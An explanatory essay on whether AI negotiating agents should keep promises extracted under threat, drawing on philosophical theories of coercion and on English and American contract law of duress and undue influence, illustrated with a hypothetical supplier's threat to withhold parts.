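# Should AI agents honor commitments extracted from them under threat?

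## What is a coerced commitment, and what changes when an AI agent makes it?

A coerced commitment is a promise that someone makes to avoid a threatened harm. A shopkeeper who tells a racketeer "I'll have the money on Friday" has made one. So has a company that agrees to a higher price because its supplier threatens to break their contract. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long considered whether anyone should keep such a promise, and game theorists have long studied when such threats succeed. The question of whether to keep these promises now also arises for AI agents, programs built on language models that pursue a goal with little supervision, because people and companies have begun to let them negotiate.

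An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The counterparty is the other side in the negotiation, whether human or AI. The threatener is whoever makes a threat, usually the counterparty.

Agents already make deals that people carry out. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each agent had $100 to spend and a short interview with its owner to guide it. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial, so the experiment is good evidence that agents can trade for people, but almost no evidence of how they respond to threats. Walmart's AI settles replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods, according to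 the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. By July 2026, trade press articles such as PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) were describing agents that close supplier deals at scale, while companies were still deciding how much authority to give them.

### A threat to withhold parts

Suppose a manufacturer's buying agent has contracted to buy parts for $100,000. Shortly before delivery, the supplier's agent says it will withhold the shipment, in breach of the contract, unless the buyer promises $30,000 more. A stoppage would cost the manufacturer $200,000, while withholding the parts would cost the supplier $10,000. The buying agent makes a coerced commitment by promising to pay the extra money after delivery, and the parts arrive.

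Two variants change what the supplier proposes to do. In the non-renewal variant, the supplier will deliver this shipment as agreed but will not renew the contract when it runs out unless the buyer promises the $30,000. The supplier is legally free not to renew. In the leak variant, the supplier's agent holds data stolen from the manufacturer and threatens to publish it.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

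In *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. The difficulty is deciding what baseline to use for "worse off" and "better off".

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The parts case meets all of Nozick's conditions for coercion, as simplified in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The supplier wants to keep the buyer from holding to the agreed price, so it threatens a stoppage that would make holding out worse than giving in. The buyer believes the threat and gives in, partly to make the stoppage less likely.

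An ordinary sale could meet nearly everything on the same list. Scott Anderson gives an example in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. If a customer badly wants a first edition of *On Liberty*, the shop owner can set an exorbitant price and "threaten" to keep the book unless the customer pays it. Most people would say the owner is driving a hard bargain. That means pressing an advantage without proposing to make the other side worse off than it would have been anyway, and a customer who refuses here only goes home without the book.

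The bookseller's proposal differs from the gunman's in how it compares with the baseline, the situation against which a proposal is judged. Each proposal has two possible outcomes, one if the recipient complies and one if they don't. If the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. For a robber's victim, that outcome is keeping the wallet and getting hurt, and people can normally keep their wallets without getting hurt. For someone talking to a travel agent, it is paying nothing and getting no holiday, which is how things already stood, so the agent's proposal is not a threat.

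Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens (a statistical baseline) or what ought to happen (a moral baseline). In his best-known example, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is a favour relative to the statistical baseline but a threat of violence relative to the moral one.

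The two baselines can also conflict in commerce. Suppose a supplier has held back every shipment for the past two years until the customer paid a little extra. Its agent now writes, "Promise us $30,000 and the parts will be there on Monday." This is an offer of prompt service when judged against the statistical baseline, under which the parts would be late, but a threat to break the contract when judged against the moral baseline, under which the supplier owes the parts on Monday for the agreed price. An agent that learned what is normal only from past dealings would classify the demand as an offer, which would give suppliers a reason to make a habit of withholding shipments.

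Nozick's own rule was that when the moral and statistical baselines differ, the one the recipient prefers applies. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the moral baseline applies. Nozick also considered a drug supplier who usually charges an addict $20 for a dose but now will sell it only if the addict also performs a disagreeable task. The addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the statistical baseline applies and the demand is a threat.

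In the non-renewal variant, a buyer whose contract has rolled over for ten years expects renewal and prefers it, so Nozick's rule would awkwardly count the supplier's refusal to continue at the old price as a threat. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, follows Harry Frankfurt in objecting that merely raising a price would then be a coercive threat. If the buyer can get a better price elsewhere, Zimmerman argues, the new terms are just unattractive. Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preferences set the baseline in every case. The Stanford entry objects that a power company's notice to a customer who does not pay would then seem to count as a coercive threat, since the customer would prefer free electricity.

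The legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer tied the baseline to rights instead. On his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often depends on whether the proposer would be violating their rights. The threat is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. The original parts case meets the first condition, because the buyer has a right to the shipment, and probably the second, unless the buyer can find the same parts elsewhere in time. The leak variant also meets the first condition. Non-renewal does not, so it counts as hard bargaining.

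Zimmerman objects that moral baselines make every argument about coercion depend on a prior argument about rights, and that once the parties have settled their rights, they no longer need the word "coercion". This is a serious problem in a dispute over whether capitalist wages are coercive, which was Zimmerman's subject. It is a smaller problem between two firms with a signed contract, because the contract already sets out most of their rights. A moral baseline therefore suits a buying agent fairly well, but it misses some threats that may be illegitimate even though they violate no rights. Kiener notes that some philosophers also count a threat to do something lawful as illegitimate when the threatener ties it improperly to the demand, as when someone threatens to report a real crime unless the culprit enrols in a clinical trial. A supplier that threatened to report the manufacturer's real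 safety violations unless it received $30,000 would be making this kind of threat. Courts have developed their own tests for which pressure is illegitimate.

Warnings also need to be distinguished from threats. Berkovski's course handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Nozick's example of an employer who announces, before a vote on forming a union, that the plant will close if the union wins. If the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to sway the vote, the announcement is a threat. If the employer would prefer to close after a union win anyway and makes the announcement only to inform, it is a warning. The case is disputed when the employer would close anyway but mentions it to influence the vote. A supplier's agent that writes "we cannot ship without another $30,000" might be reporting a flooded warehouse or inventing one. The buying agent cannot tell which from the wording,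 and needs to know what the supplier would do if it had no one to influence.

### Four decisions

People talk about "giving in to extortion" as if it were a single act. In the parts case it covers four decisions.

The first choice is whether to yield to the threatener's demand. The second is whether to yield by making a promise, since the buyer could instead pay on the spot. The third is whether to perform the promise or repudiate it, that is, declare that one will not perform. This choice comes later, when the parts have arrived and the $30,000 falls due. The agent might make any of these choices, but so might the principal or the developer who trained the agent months earlier.

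Whether the agent should make the promise is a separate question from whether the promise should be kept. One could hold that the agent should promise, because $200,000 is at stake, and that the manufacturer should then refuse to pay, or that the agent should never have promised but must now keep its word. The table gives each side's gain or loss compared with the contract going ahead as signed. It leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations and effects on later deals.

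| What happens | Manufacturer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses; supplier ships anyway | $0 | $0 |
| Agent refuses; supplier withholds | −$200,000 | −$10,000 |
| Agent pays at once; supplier ships | −$30,000 | +$30,000 |
| Agent promises; supplier ships; manufacturer pays | −$30,000 | +$30,000 |
| Agent promises; supplier ships; manufacturer repudiates | $0 | $0 |

Once the parts arrive, a manufacturer that promised to pay still has the money and can decide again whether to hand it over. If it had paid at once, it could only try to get the money back. The stoppage can no longer happen, so the manufacturer needs a reason to pay other than the danger that produced the promise. That reason could be a legal duty, a moral duty, or the value of being believed next time.

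The supplier can work this out too. It values a promise only at what it expects to collect, so if it foresees repudiation, it will ask for cash up front. A promise therefore gets an agent out of a threat only if the threatener thinks the agent will probably keep it. This makes coerced commitments harder to deal with than plain robbery, and it affects whether threats are worth making.

In the leak case, the danger remains after the agent promises, because the supplier still holds the data and can publish it if the manufacturer refuses to honor the promise, or even after the manufacturer has paid. In the non-renewal case, the $30,000 buys something the supplier did not already owe.

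A promise may still count even if the demand for it was coercive. Kiener points out that a threat can be a wrongful interference and still be too slight to invalidate the victim's consent. For example, someone who signs a contract to save a window from being broken might have been able to escape the threat some other way, or to claim compensation afterwards.

### What is different about AI agents

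A human purchasing manager can also make a promise under threat and leave the employer to deal with it. Some of the differences described below between AI agents and people are therefore differences of degree.

The plainest difference is that an AI agent can negotiate with many parties at once. *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table*, from Human Progress, draws on a book by Remko Van Hoek and Mary Lacity to report that Walmart and the shipping company Maersk use agents to negotiate with their many small suppliers, and that one such bot can run 2,000 negotiations at the same time. Those negotiations would normally share a policy, a rule fixed in advance for how the agent responds to each kind of situation. Two thousand human buyers would vary in nerve and temper, so a threatener who broke one would learn little about the rest. But if one copy of an agent promises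 $30,000 under pressure, the threatener has learned roughly what all the others will do, though not exactly, because a language model's answers contain some randomness. At $30,000 each, 2,000 such promises would come to $60 million. A firm policy of refusal would also apply to all 2,000 negotiations, as would any mistakes in it.

Developers can also shape how an agent responds to threats far more directly than an employer can shape how a manager does, so if an agent yields too easily, its developers could have built it differently. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models respond to one type of threat exactly as they respond to another. They compared written instructions, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and scaffolding, in which ordinary code splits the task into separate prompts.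 Across 101 scenarios, fine-tuning and the best scaffolding matched the two responses much more closely than instructions alone. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that the response could be adjusted.

It is less certain whether outsiders could check such a disposition. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that future advanced AIs might make credible commitments that humans cannot, because others could verify them using interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internal workings) or auditable published specifications of the AIs' behaviour. Inspection would help an agent that holds firm but hurt one that would give in. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept, and otherwise settles for no less than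 half.

An AI agent may also feel no fear, though this matters only on some theories of coercion. Frankfurt held that a coercive threat arouses a desire so powerful that it moves the victim whether or not the victim thinks complying is reasonable. Joel Feinberg measured coercion by how frightening and unwelcome the victim finds the threat. If an agent feels no fear in the ordinary sense, it is hard to see how either account could apply to it. Nozick's conditions require only that the recipient treat the threatened consequence as a reason to comply. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, similarly define coercion between AI agents as changing the target's incentives by threatening and imposing costs. They note that agents may have no subjective experience of harm, but that a threat can still reach things they depend on, such as their tools, their performance scores and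 the completion of their task. Nozick's conditions also assume that the same person receives the threat, chooses the reply and bears the harm. In the parts case, the agent receives the threat and chooses the reply, but the $200,000 loss would fall on its principal, the manufacturer.

That principal may not be watching. In Project Deal, agents closed deals without going back to their humans for approval, an arrangement that Anthropic said it did not recommend for real use. Walmart's replenishment system also works without human approval. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that agents can probably commit a person to a transaction under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law adopted by 49 US states, even when software acts on both sides and no human reviews the transaction. The Act lets individuals avoid some transactions if they had no opportunity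 to prevent or correct an error, but a promise made under threat is not obviously an error, since the agent may have meant exactly what it wrote. A manager who receives the supplier's threat can call someone before replying, whereas an agent with full authority may reply within seconds, and the manufacturer may not learn of the promise until the $30,000 bill arrives.

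## When does the law set aside an agreement made under threat?

The manufacturer can refuse to pay the $30,000 bill when it arrives. If the supplier sues, the manufacturer's best defence is duress, the legal ground for setting aside an agreement obtained by an illegitimate threat. In commercial disputes, the claim is usually economic duress, where the threat is to the victim's financial interests.

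In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), Lord Burrows of the UK Supreme Court listed the elements of economic duress in English law. The threat must be illegitimate, it must have caused the victim to agree, and the victim must have had no reasonable alternative to giving in. American courts use a similar test. The usual reference is section 175 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that is not a statute but that judges often follow. Under section 175, a victim can cancel an agreement if the other party's improper threat induced it and left the victim no reasonable alternative.

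None of these elements requires the victim to be afraid. In *The Universe Sentinel*, a case about a trade union's pressure on a shipowner, Lord Diplock explained that victims of economic duress usually know exactly what they are agreeing to. They can withdraw because the pressure was illegitimate. A buying agent that agreed because $30,000 is less than $200,000 could therefore meet the test, just as a frightened manager could.

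### Void and voidable

An agreement made under threat is normally voidable, which means it is valid until the wronged party chooses to cancel it. Section 174 of the Restatement covers the rarer case of physical compulsion, such as when someone grabs your hand and forces it to sign. You haven't agreed to anything in that case, so the agreement is void and never had any legal effect.

Because an agreement made under threat is usually voidable rather than void, the victim has to act to cancel it. A manufacturer that does nothing remains bound by its promise. It can also choose to keep the deal, perhaps because the market price of the parts has since risen by more than $30,000, and the supplier cannot then use its own threat as grounds to cancel. If a victim hands over goods under a voidable sale and the threatener resells them before the victim cancels, a buyer who knew nothing of the threat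 can usually keep them, whereas under a void sale the original owner could usually take them back.

Sometimes the threat comes from someone outside the agreement. Suppose a hacker threatens to shut down the manufacturer's factory unless the manufacturer guarantees the hacker's loan from a bank. Under section 175 the manufacturer can cancel the guarantee, unless the bank acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the threat, and either gave value or relied materially on the guarantee. A bank that innocently paid out the loan could therefore enforce the guarantee.

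### Threats to life, and what counts as a cause

The leading case on causation is *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), decided by the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia. Alexander Barton was managing director of Landmark, a property company, and Alexander Armstrong was its chairman and largest shareholder. In January 1967 Barton signed a deed to buy out Armstrong's interest for $140,000, plus $180,000 for shares. A year later Barton sued to have the deed set aside, alleging that Armstrong had threatened to have him murdered.

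The trial judge believed Barton about the threats but found that he had signed mainly out of commercial necessity. An Australian appeal court then ruled against Barton because he could not show that he would have refused to sign if he had not been threatened. The Privy Council reversed that decision by three votes to two. The majority held that the threats only had to be one of Barton's reasons for signing, even if he might well have signed anyway, and that Armstrong had to prove they had contributed nothing. They took this rule from the law of fraud, where a liar cannot keep a contract by arguing that the victim had other reasons to agree. They described the deeds as void as far as Barton was concerned, although English courts now treat contracts made under duress as voidable.

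Victims of economic pressure face a harder test. Lord Goff said in *The Evia Luck* that the pressure must be a "significant cause" of the agreement. In *Huyton v Cremer* (1999), the judge refused to set aside an agreement partly because the pressure had not done enough to bring it about. The difference makes sense, since almost every commercial agreement involves some financial pressure and very few involve death threats.

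In the parts case, causation looks easy to prove, because nobody promises an extra $30,000 for goods already under contract without some reason. It would be harder to prove if the supplier's agent had mixed its threat with a plausible story about rising costs. The manufacturer could rerun the negotiation many times without the threat and count how often its agent still agreed to pay more. Barton had no evidence of this kind, because nobody could run that experiment on a human manager. It is unclear how much weight a court would give the results.

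### Threats to break a contract

Before courts recognised economic duress, they often dealt with extorted price increases in another way. In *Alaska Packers' Ass'n v. Domenico* (1902), a Ninth Circuit case, a salmon company had hired men in San Francisco to sail to Alaska and fish for the season. It promised some $50 and others $60, plus two cents per salmon. After reaching Alaska, the men stopped work and demanded $100. The season was short and the company could not find replacements there, so its superintendent signed new contracts. When the men returned to San Francisco, the company would pay only the original wages.

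The men sued for the rest and lost on appeal. A promise normally needs consideration, something given in return, to be binding, and the men had offered only the work they already owed. The same argument would help the manufacturer, since the supplier offered nothing for the $30,000 except parts it had already agreed to deliver.

This rule also makes harmless renegotiations unenforceable. If the price of steel doubles and a buyer willingly agrees to share the cost, the supplier still gives nothing new in return. The American Uniform Commercial Code therefore lets the parties to a sale of goods change their contract without fresh consideration if they act in good faith. English courts similarly relaxed the rule in *Williams v Roffey Bros* (1989), where a contractor had promised a struggling carpenter extra money to finish some flats. The Court of Appeal enforced the promise because the contractor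 gained a practical benefit from it and the carpenter had not used duress. Once courts began to enforce some of these promises, they needed the doctrine of duress to identify the extorted ones.

The best-known American example is the New York Court of Appeals' *Austin Instrument v Loral Corp* (1971). Loral had a $6 million contract to make radar sets for the US Navy, which set a delivery schedule and damages for late delivery. Austin was supplying 23 of the 40 precision gear parts Loral needed. When Loral won a second Navy contract, Austin demanded the order for all 40 parts, including those for which it was not the lowest bidder. It also demanded higher prices under the existing contract, even for parts it had already delivered, and stopped deliveries.

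Loral asked the ten other manufacturers on its approved list, and none could deliver in time. It gave in and told Austin in writing that it had no choice. After the last delivery, Loral sought to recover the price increases, about $22,000, and won by four votes to three.

The New York Court of Appeals required Loral to prove more than Austin's threat to break the contract. Loral also had to show that it could not get the parts elsewhere in reasonable time, and that suing Austin for breach would not have been an adequate remedy. Damages paid years later would not have kept its Navy contract on schedule. Casebooks now present the case as a classic example of economic duress, but three of the seven judges dissented because they thought Loral had not clearly proved that it lacked alternatives.

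*Duress by Threat* (2016), from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, illustrates the same limit with a supplier who threatens to hold up goods. The threat is not duress if the buyer could have bought identical goods from someone else. The textbook adds that it does not matter whether the victim was unusually timid, because the test of inducement is subjective. An AI agent that gives in too readily would not lose the defence for that reason alone, but it could easily lose it by giving in before it had looked for another supplier.

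### Threats to do something lawful

A threat to break a contract is fairly easy to call illegitimate, because breaking a contract is unlawful. Cases are harder when the threatener has every right to do what it threatens. Blackmail shows that such threats can still be wrong. A blackmailer may be free to reveal a true secret, and may even have a duty to report it, but Lord Atkin said in 1937 that the blackmailer must justify the demand for money.

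Under Section 176 of the Restatement, several lawful threats are improper even if the resulting bargain is fair. These include threats of criminal prosecution, threats to bring a civil lawsuit in bad faith, and threats that breach the duty of good faith under a contract with the victim. The rule on good faith is the American rule closest to the parts case. Some other threats are improper if the resulting bargain is unfair, for example when carrying out the threat would hurt the victim without much benefiting the threatener, or when the threatener's earlier unfair dealing made the threat more effective.

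English law has no general duty of good faith in contracting and no rule against unequal bargaining power, so it leaves much less room for duress by lawful threats. In *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher* (1994), Gallaher, the sole English distributor of several popular cigarette brands, delivered a consignment to the wrong CTN warehouse. Thieves stole it before Gallaher could move it. Gallaher wrongly believed that CTN had to bear the loss and demanded the £17,000 price, threatening to withdraw CTN's credit on future orders. CTN paid, then sued to get its money back.

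The Court of Appeal let Gallaher keep the £17,000. Both parties were trading companies, and Gallaher was free to refuse credit for any reason or none. Lord Justice Steyn called it "critically important" that Gallaher honestly thought it was owed the money. The decision left open whether Gallaher could have kept the money if it had known it wasn't owed, and the judges in *Times Travel* later disagreed on that question.

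### The airline and the travel agent

Times Travel was a small travel agent in Birmingham that sold almost nothing but tickets for Pakistan International Airlines, then the only airline flying directly between the UK and Pakistan. Several travel agents claimed that the airline owed them commission, and some sued. Times Travel, under pressure from the airline, did not join them.

On 14 September 2012 the airline gave notice that it would end its agents' contracts at the end of October and offered them new ones. Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. The trial judge found that the cut would have put Times Travel out of business if it had lasted much longer. Times Travel asked to take away a draft of the new contract and get legal advice, but the airline did not let it, and it signed on 24 September. The contract released the airline from all claims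 for past commission, the largest of which was worth about £1.2 million before interest.

The airline had the right to end the old contract and cut the allocation, so its threat was lawful. But it owed most of the commission. The trial judge upheld the £1.2 million claim and another of about £57,000 for commission on fuel surcharges, but rejected a third of roughly £250,000 to £300,000. The judge also found that the airline had genuinely believed it did not owe the £1.2 million.

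Times Travel won at trial, where the judge let it cancel the new contract for economic duress. It lost in the Court of Appeal and again in the UK Supreme Court. All five justices agreed that a lawful threat can amount to duress, that this will rarely happen between businesses, and that it had not happened here, though they disagreed about why.

Lord Hodge, with three other judges agreeing, reviewed the cases that victims of lawful threats had won and found only two kinds of conduct in them. One was using knowledge of a crime to extract a benefit. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), for example, a father took on debts after a bank hinted that it would otherwise prosecute his son for forgery.

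The other was using illegitimate means to put someone in a weak position and then making them give up a legal claim. In *The Cenk K* (2012), shipowners broke a contract to carry scrap metal to China, then promised to find another ship and pay full compensation. The charterers relied on this promise and did not look for a ship themselves. When time had nearly run out, the owners offered a substitute only if the charterers gave up their claim to compensation. In *Borrelli v Ting* (2010), the former head of a collapsed company used forgery and false evidence to oppose a scheme to raise money for its liquidation, and dropped his opposition only when the liquidators agreed not to pursue him.

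Compared with the conduct in these cases, the airline had only used its monopoly. Lord Hodge called the ticket cut "hard-nosed", but thought duress required more reprehensible conduct, such as the deception in *The Cenk K*.

Lord Burrows would have treated a lawful threat used to make someone give up a claim as illegitimate if the threatener had deliberately created or increased the victim's vulnerability and did not genuinely believe it had a defence to the claim. The airline's ticket cut met the first condition. On his test, Times Travel lost only because it could not prove the second, that the airline had acted in bad faith.

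The two tests would have given different results if the airline had known that it owed the £1.2 million. Lord Burrows would have let Times Travel cancel the contract, but Lord Hodge would have required some further misconduct. They would also have disagreed about *CTN* if Gallaher had known that CTN did not owe the £17,000.

Lord Hodge objected that businesses often press claims they doubt to get a better settlement, and that it is very hard to prove what a company believed about its legal position. Lord Burrows answered that courts deal with such questions all the time, and that the more unreasonable a belief is, the more evidence they will want before accepting that anyone held it. He also thought "reprehensible" was too vague a standard for commercial law. That seems right, especially for anyone writing rules for a negotiating agent, because whether the other side knows it owes the money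 is a question of fact, even if the answer is hard to find. But four of the five justices took Lord Hodge's view, so his test is the law.

The UK Supreme Court returned to duress in *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023). Ukraine had borrowed $3 billion from Russia in 2013 by issuing bonds, which it failed to repay in 2015. It argued that Russia had restricted trade and threatened its territory to force it to borrow. According to Linklaters' *Ukraine’s defence of duress exerted by Russia to go to trial*, the judges took their standard for illegitimate pressure from *Times Travel*.

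The majority separated the two kinds of pressure. Trade restrictions are a normal part of statecraft, so they could not amount to duress on their own. Threats of force could amount to duress, and Ukraine was entitled to a trial on them. At trial, the bondholder would have to prove that any threats of force had *not* contributed to Ukraine's decision, as Armstrong had to in *Barton*. The trade pressure would still be relevant as background, since it might have made the threats of force more effective. Lord Carnwath dissented on this issue, arguing that the economic and physical threats were part of one course of action and did not need to be separated. Under the majority's approach, if a buying agent received a lawful threat and an unlawful one in the same conversation, only the unlawful one would be likely to support a defence.

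Other systems are more generous to a party in Times Travel's position. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules that businesses can adopt for international contracts, let a party cancel a contract if an unjustified threat was so imminent and serious that it left no reasonable alternative. A threat is unjustified if the threatened act is wrongful, or if it is wrongful to use that act to obtain the contract. French law goes further. Under article 1143 of the Civil Code, duress includes abusing the other party's dependence to obtain a commitment it would not otherwise have made, if the abuser gains a manifestly excessive advantage. Times Travel, which depended on one airline for nearly all its business and gave up more than £1 million in claims, would at least have had a serious argument in a French court.

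### Losing the right to cancel

A victim can lose the right to cancel by affirming the agreement, which means confirming it through their conduct after the pressure has ended. The buyers did this in *North Ocean Shipping v Hyundai* (1979), one of the first English cases to recognise economic duress. A shipyard had agreed to build a tanker for a fixed price in dollars. When the dollar lost value, the yard demanded 10% more on the remaining payments. The buyers had already arranged a profitable charter for the ship, so they paid, making clear at first that they did not accept the demand. They then took delivery without protest and waited about eight months before claiming the money back. The judge held that the yard had used economic duress but the buyers had affirmed the new price by waiting.

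Loral won even though it also waited, asking for a refund only after Austin had delivered the last part under the second contract. The New York Court of Appeals agreed that a victim must act promptly, but accepted that Loral had reason to fear another stoppage as long as it still needed parts from Austin. The time for acting therefore starts when the pressure ends, which may be long after the signing, and it has no fixed length.

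Protesting at the time helps a victim's claim of duress but is not strictly necessary. In the Privy Council's *Pao On and others v Lau Yiu Long and another* (1979), Lord Scarman listed protest among the things a court should consider, along with whether the victim had an alternative, had independent advice, and took steps to escape the agreement afterwards. The defendants had given a guarantee after the other side threatened to break an existing contract. They lost the case, having weighed the risks and decided that giving the guarantee was better than going to court. A victim who calmly decides that agreeing is better than the alternatives can still plead duress today, but should expect the court to ask whether those alternatives were really so bad.

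These rules are awkward for a company whose agent negotiates unsupervised. Language models tend to be polite, and a message like "Happy to agree, thanks for your flexibility" would be poor evidence of protest. If the manufacturer's accounts software then paid the $30,000 automatically, or its agent placed the next order at the higher price, the supplier could argue that the company had affirmed the deal before anyone there had read it. An agent that has to yield could protect its principal by stating in writing that it is agreeing only because of the threat and telling a human immediately. But a supplier who reads such a message may demand cash before shipping.

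### The parts case and its two variants

In the original case, the manufacturer can probably cancel its promise. The supplier's threat to break its contract clearly caused the promise. English courts would normally treat that threat as illegitimate, and American courts as a breach of good faith unless the supplier had a real commercial reason for asking for more.

The manufacturer's defence is weakest on whether it had a reasonable alternative. If another firm could have supplied the parts before the factory stopped, the defence fails. The supplier might also argue that the manufacturer should have let it default and then sued for the $200,000. That argument is stronger if the supplier could easily pay. It is weaker if the contract caps the supplier's liability, as many supply contracts do, or if the stoppage would lose the manufacturer customers whose value is hard to prove. If the defence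 succeeds, the original contract stands and the manufacturer owes only $100,000 for the parts.

Under English law, the manufacturer almost certainly has to pay in the non-renewal variant. The supplier is free not to renew, and it is asking for money in return for something it does not yet owe. The demand does not meet Lord Hodge's test, and Lord Burrows said expressly that his own test would not apply to this kind of demand, since there is no existing right for the supplier to be dishonest about.

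*Dold v Murphy*, a 2020 decision of the New Zealand Court of Appeal, shows how far this freedom goes. Three people owned a tourism company and received an offer of AUD 112 million for it. One, who held 6.2% of the shares, refused to sell unless the other two each paid an extra AUD 2 million. Both paid, and one later sued to recover the money but lost. An American court could in theory find the supplier's threat improper if the new terms were unfair enough, but judges rarely set aside an agreement because one business bargained hard with another.

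The answer could change if the supplier already owed the manufacturer $30,000 for late deliveries and would renew only if the manufacturer dropped that claim. Times Travel was in the manufacturer's position. In England, the manufacturer would have to show that the supplier had used reprehensible means to weaken its position, such as falsely promising to pay so that the manufacturer would not arrange another source of parts.

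The leak variant is the clearest of the three. Demanding money for not publishing stolen data is blackmail, and publishing it would probably be unlawful too, so the threat is illegitimate in both England and the United States. In England the manufacturer might not need to show that it had no reasonable alternative, because Lord Burrows noted that this element appears to apply only to economic duress. American courts would require it, but asking a judge for an order against publication is a poor alternative when the supplier's agent can post the files in seconds. The manufacturer is also unlikely to lose its right to set the agreement aside by waiting, since the pressure continues for as long as the supplier holds the data. The supplier is unlikely to sue for the $30,000 anyway, because it would have to explain to a court how it obtained the promise.

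## When can pressure without a threat undo an agreement?

Suppose the supplier's agent in the parts case makes no threat. It messages the buying agent all night, says the supplier's workers will suffer if the price stays the same, and insists on an answer before morning. By dawn the buying agent has promised the extra $30,000. Duress requires a threat, so the manufacturer would have to plead undue influence, the legal ground for undoing an agreement that someone obtained by abusing trust or dominance.

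### Trust, and a deal that needs explaining

The leading English case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (No 2)* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said he had used undue influence to get her signature. Seven of the wives were in dispute with a bank, and the eighth was suing a solicitor. Four of the seven won their appeals, though Mrs Etridge did not.

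Lord Nicholls described two ways to prove undue influence. A victim can prove specific acts of improper pressure, which is called actual undue influence. These acts include unlawful threats, so this route overlaps with duress. Or the victim can rely on presumed undue influence by showing that they trusted the other party with their financial affairs and that the transaction "calls for explanation". The other party must then produce evidence that they did not abuse that trust.

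In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, courts presume that one party has influence over the other, but they don't presume this in marriage. Even a solicitor's client must show that the deal calls for explanation before a court will presume undue influence. Lord Nicholls noted that without this requirement, courts would have to presume undue influence behind every child's Christmas present to a parent. A wife's guarantee of her husband's business loan does not normally call for explanation, since the family often lives on income from the business.

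The test of oddness comes from *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1871 and gave it everything she had. She left in 1879 and sued the superior, Miss Skinner, to recover her property. The Spectator reported that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good, though not legal, advice. But the sisterhood's rules required her to obey the superior and to ask permission before consulting outsiders. Lord Justice Lindley said that when a gift is too large to explain by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives, the recipient must justify it. The Court of Appeal held that Miss Allcard could have had her gifts set aside, but it rejected her claim by two judges to one because she had waited about six years after leaving to sue.

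In American law, section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies them in assuming the persuader will not act against their welfare. The resulting agreement is voidable, as it is for duress. LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller* summarises a case in which Maine's highest court adopted this definition. The buyers' undisclosed agents had persuaded a woman with a known history of psychiatric illness to sell her land for far too little, without independent advice, and the court let her cancel the sale.

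Some American courts do not require a relationship of trust. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), decided by the California Court of Appeal, a teacher resigned the day after police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity. He alleged that the superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment when he had gone 40 hours without sleep. By his account, they said there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned at once. The charges were dismissed a month later. The court held that this was not duress, because the district had a right and even a duty to start dismissal proceedings. But it let him pursue a claim of undue influence, which it described as excessive pressure on someone vulnerable to it.

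The court listed seven common signs of such pressure: an unusual time, an unusual place, a demand to finish at once, heavy emphasis on the dangers of delay, several persuaders against one person, the absence of advisers, and claims that there is no time to consult any. It added that someone who buys a dress on impulse, or desert land because of a seller's glowing forecast, cannot use the doctrine to escape a bad bargain.

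Unconscionability is a separate ground for escaping a contract. It applies when a stronger party exploits someone's serious disadvantage, often to get grossly unfair terms. The victim need not have trusted or obeyed anyone. English courts apply it only to morally reprehensible conduct. In a gambler's suit against a casino, Australia's High Court required proof that the stronger party knew of the weakness and preyed on it.

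### Impaired judgment or exploitation?

Lawyers disagree about what makes undue influence objectionable. Peter Birks and Nyuk Yin Chin argued that the problem is the victim's impaired consent, even if the other party did nothing wicked. *Allcard* supports them, since nobody accused Miss Skinner of acting wrongfully. Sir Martin Nourse relied on *Allcard* in *Hammond v Osborn* (2002). In that case, a frail man gave about £300,000 of investments to a woman who helped look after him, which left him with a large tax bill and too little to live on. Other judges and scholars think the doctrine punishes exploitation, and point out that the cases constantly refer to abuse and domination. Mindy Chen-Wishart argues that any account that looks at only one side will fail.

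For software, the choice affects what a court would have to find out. If the problem is impaired judgment, the manufacturer would have to show that the pressure distorted its agent's decision. Repeated pressure can affect an agent's decisions even if the agent feels no fear or fatigue, because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including fifty complaints and ten of its own apologies. As with a threat, the manufacturer could measure the effect by rerunning the negotiation without the pressure.

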